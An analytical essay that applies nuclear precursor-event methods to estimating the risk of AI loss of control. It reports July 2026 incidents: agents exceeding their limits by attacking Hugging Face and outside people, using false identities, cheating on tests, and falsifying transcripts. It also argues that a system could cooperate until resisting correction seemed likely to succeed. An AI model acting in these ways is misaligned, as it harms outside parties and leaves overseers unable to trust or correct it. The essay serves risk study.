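A company can measure the strength of the AI research loop while the loop is still weak. Nobody has a similar equation for a loss of control, but several incidents in July 2026 contained some of its steps. Safety engineers call such incidents precursor events, and nuclear regulators have long used them to estimate the frequency of accidents that are rare or have never happened.

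### Estimating accidents from near misses

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) carried out the first American study of this type, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They screened about 19,400 reports of unusual events at reactors from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. They then estimated the probability that each precursor would have ended in severe damage to the reactor's core.

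If something had gone wrong, such as a loss of outside power, they worked out the chance that the remaining safety systems would fail too. If a routine test had found a safety system broken, they also had to estimate how likely the plant was to need that system before anyone repaired it. Suppose a monthly test finds a broken pump. On average, it will have been broken for half a month, or 1/24 of a year. If the plant needs the pump once every two years, and the only other backup fails one time in 100, the probability of core damage is 1/24 × 1/2 × 1/100, or about 1 in 4,800.

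Adding up these probabilities gives an expected number of accidents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island counts as 1 because the core was damaged. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) lists the values for the 52 most serious events, including 0.39 for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and 0.25 for an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978. The 52 values add up to about 1.94. American reactors had run for a total of 432 years, so the rate is 4.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years, the upper end of the study's range of 1.7 to 4.5.

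Three Mile Island accounts for about half of that total. In the preface, the director of the centre that produced the study wrote that the estimate could be two to three times too low, or ten or even a hundred times too high.

### The dispute over the nuclear estimate

An industry review soon concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high, as Minogue (1983) reported in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*. The reviewers gave operators more credit for improvising and assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work. They also counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from the last few of those years.

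The Browns Ferry fire shows how much the two groups differed. The core would have been damaged if the high-pressure pumps had failed to supply water and the operators had then been unable to lower the pressure or to pump in water at low pressure.

| Failure | Original study | Industry review |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |

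With the original values, the probability of damage is 1 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.33. With the industry's values, it is 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035. The published totals are close, at 0.39 and just under 0.004. The two groups' estimates of the probability of damage from the same fire therefore differed by a factor of about 100.

After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years. Risk models of individual plants gave an average of about 0.3. Minogue considered the overall accident frequency the study's least reliable result, because each further step towards an accident depends more on analysis and less on observation. He thought the method was most dependable for identifying which events deserved attention.

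Basin and colleagues add that the estimate describes the past and shouldn't be used to predict the future, because plants had changed their equipment and procedures in response to the same events. A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was only 0.25 per thousand reactor-years. Minogue cautiously read this as a sign of improvement, though the estimate was based on few serious events.

### The incidents of July 2026

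That July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the tests' automatic scorer worked. The attack wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many ended at once.

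Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This gives the following counts.

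| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour of a security alert.

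The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The overall rate of 8% applies only to this exercise, so multiplying it by the number of agents in ordinary use would be meaningless.

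A precursor study also needs complete and accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, one investigator wrote that the team had no strong reason to expect these agents to sabotage the inquiry, but that such investigations will probably get harder.

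Even with good records, the number of precursors depends on how a precursor is defined. Forester's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents. A status report, 1982-1983* lists 109 nuclear events in two years, using a cut-off of one in a million for the probability of core damage. Of the 169 precursors in the original study, only 52 had a probability of about one in a thousand or more. A count of AI incidents that included both cheating on a test and an attack on a company would be just as hard to interpret.

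### Whether any indicator gave warning

Before July, researchers had measured both what agents could do and how they misbehaved. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). This showed that agents were becoming able to carry out long attacks, but not that they would attack anyone without permission.

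Measurements of behaviour came closer to a warning. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of a METR report from May, mentions 44 incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes, about 25 of which involved deception. Agents also cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. Someone who read those figures in May had good reason to expect more cheating on hard tasks, and both July incidents arose from attempts to complete a hard task.

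A warning stated in advance has to name the event, the signal and the period. For example, someone could have announced in May that if any model completed both of AISI's networks, an AI agent would attack an outside organisation within six months. That rule would have been correct. But no published indicator appears to have come with such a rule, and an indicator gets no credit for a rule written now.

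In hindsight, people can almost always find a signal. Suppose each of 20 published measures has a 20% chance of looking alarming in any given quarter, whatever happens next. The chance that at least one looks alarming is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. Company records have the same problem. OpenAI started the period under investigation on 26 June to include "precursor activity", but this label came after the attack.

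The people closest to the incidents hadn't expected them to be so serious. AISI says the severity was greater than it had anticipated, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. One of the Hugging Face investigators published a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The earlier measurements therefore showed the right kind of behaviour but gave little indication of its scale or timing.

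Better incident counts, one of the metrics Chan and colleagues had proposed, might have helped. The nuclear study was possible only because operators had been filing reports for years.

### The probability that an incident becomes lasting

To apply the nuclear method to AI, we would multiply the number of serious incidents a year by the probability, p, that an incident becomes a lasting loss of control. If there were 20 serious incidents a year, we should expect two lasting losses of control a year if p is one in ten, but only one every 50,000 years if p is one in a million. Nobody knows p, and we can't learn it by counting incidents more carefully.

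Nuclear engineers could estimate the equivalent number from tests of pumps and valves. For AI, someone would have to estimate how often agents could keep running after their developer tried to stop them, obtain computing power elsewhere, and withstand later attempts to remove them. The July incidents provide little data on these steps because the activity stopped when the runs ended.

The fact that no incident has become lasting does set a limit on p. If incidents are independent, the chance that all n of them stop short is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

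p ≤ 3/n

With 20 incidents and no lasting loss of control, the bound is 15%, or 13.9% by the exact formula. The true value of p could be far below 15%, since the same record would be even more likely if p were zero. Showing that p is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 incidents with no lasting loss of control.

Five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 AISI runs, so the same formula puts their average rate below about 7%. If those runs were evenly divided, however, each model had only about nine. A model that took unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5 would have a one-in-eight chance of taking none in nine runs, so the data can't show that all five are safer than Mythos 5.

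### Shared causes

The 3/n limit holds only if the incidents are independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together, and many of their runs ended at the same time. Counting them as 700 separate trials would put p below 0.4%, but counting them as one incident gives an upper bound of 95%, which is too high to be informative. AISI likewise reports that its 19 actions "were not separate incidents". Most came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

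If 20 incidents come from only five independent groups, the exact bound rises from 13.9% to 45%. The number of independent groups is often unclear because different models may share training methods and different companies may rely on the same safeguards.

Shared causes also make it risky to multiply the probabilities of separate steps. Suppose that a lasting loss of control requires people to fail to notice the agents in time, fail to cut off their computing power and fail to remove them later. If the probabilities of these failures are 30%, 5% and 2%, and the failures are independent, the combined probability is 0.03%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the agents are so capable that the probabilities become 80%, 50% and 50%. The combined probability rises to about 2%, nearly 70 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the case in which one cause weakens every safeguard. Minogue named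 failures with a common cause among the main reasons why nuclear risk models and precursor studies gave different results.

### Whether weaker systems reveal how stronger ones will behave

The bound also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI systems will be able to resist correction, and that if they can, half of their incidents would become lasting. The probability that the next incident becomes lasting would then be about 5%, even after 3,000 harmless incidents with older systems.

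One reason to expect such a change is that a system might resist correction only once it was likely enough to succeed. Suppose a system has an aim that correction would frustrate, and that it would lose four times as much by failing to resist as it would gain by succeeding. Resisting is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the system judges this correctly, it will cooperate when its chance is 10%, 40% or 70%, and resist when it reaches 85%. Below the threshold, it would behave exactly like a system with no such aim. A record of cooperation over that range would be equally likely from either kind of system, so it would be no evidence about which kind people were dealing with.

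This argument requires the system to have consistent aims and good judgement about the chance of getting caught, but not to hate anyone or want power for its own sake. The agents in July showed neither consistent aims nor good judgement very clearly. They took conspicuous risks for a test score, and AISI can't be certain when its agents understood that their actions affected the real world.

The main reply is that a system with imperfect judgement would sometimes make an attempt too early. Suppose a weaker system acts only when it estimates its chance of success at above 80%. Its real chance is 30%, but in one run out of 10,000 it mistakenly makes an estimate above 80%. In a million runs it would make 100 attempts, and about 70 would fail. People would probably notice some of these failures before any system could succeed reliably. Many of the component behaviours are also useful for ordinary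 tasks, so they should appear early even in systems with no long-term aim. AISI thinks its agents' deception arose this way, as a by-product of trying to finish the exercise.

The incidents support this reply as it applies to the components of a loss of control. Deception, unauthorised access and coordination between agents all appeared while people could still stop the systems. The incidents provide much less evidence about resistance to correction, because completing a task and avoiding correction are different aims.

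Developers' responses to misbehaviour could also make weaker systems less informative. Suppose people detect 80 of 100 cases, and retraining then removes 90% of the detectable kind but none of the hidden kind. Eight detectable cases and 20 hidden ones remain, so known incidents have fallen by 90% but the true total has fallen by only 72%. The subtitle of the Planned Obsolescence post calls the Hugging Face attack a warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

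Some of this disagreement can be tested. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly, whether particular training runs reinforced it, and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. A gradual rise in misbehaviour from one model to the next would support the view that weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave. The evidence would be stronger if researchers predicted each new model's rate of unsanctioned actions before testing it and the predictions proved accurate.

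A sudden rise would favour the opposite view, especially if the model's skills had improved only gradually. Researchers could also test the question by varying how likely an agent thinks it is to get caught. If misbehaviour fell steadily as the apparent risk rose, supervised runs would still be informative. If it was common when detection seemed unlikely but vanished once detection seemed likely, a clean record under supervision would be very weak evidence of how the agent behaves unsupervised. The experiment would have to account for models that recognise it as a test.

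AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Clumsy, failed attempts by older models would suggest that the July events had visible forerunners. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because the older models may have lacked the ability to try, or AISI may have given them easier tasks.
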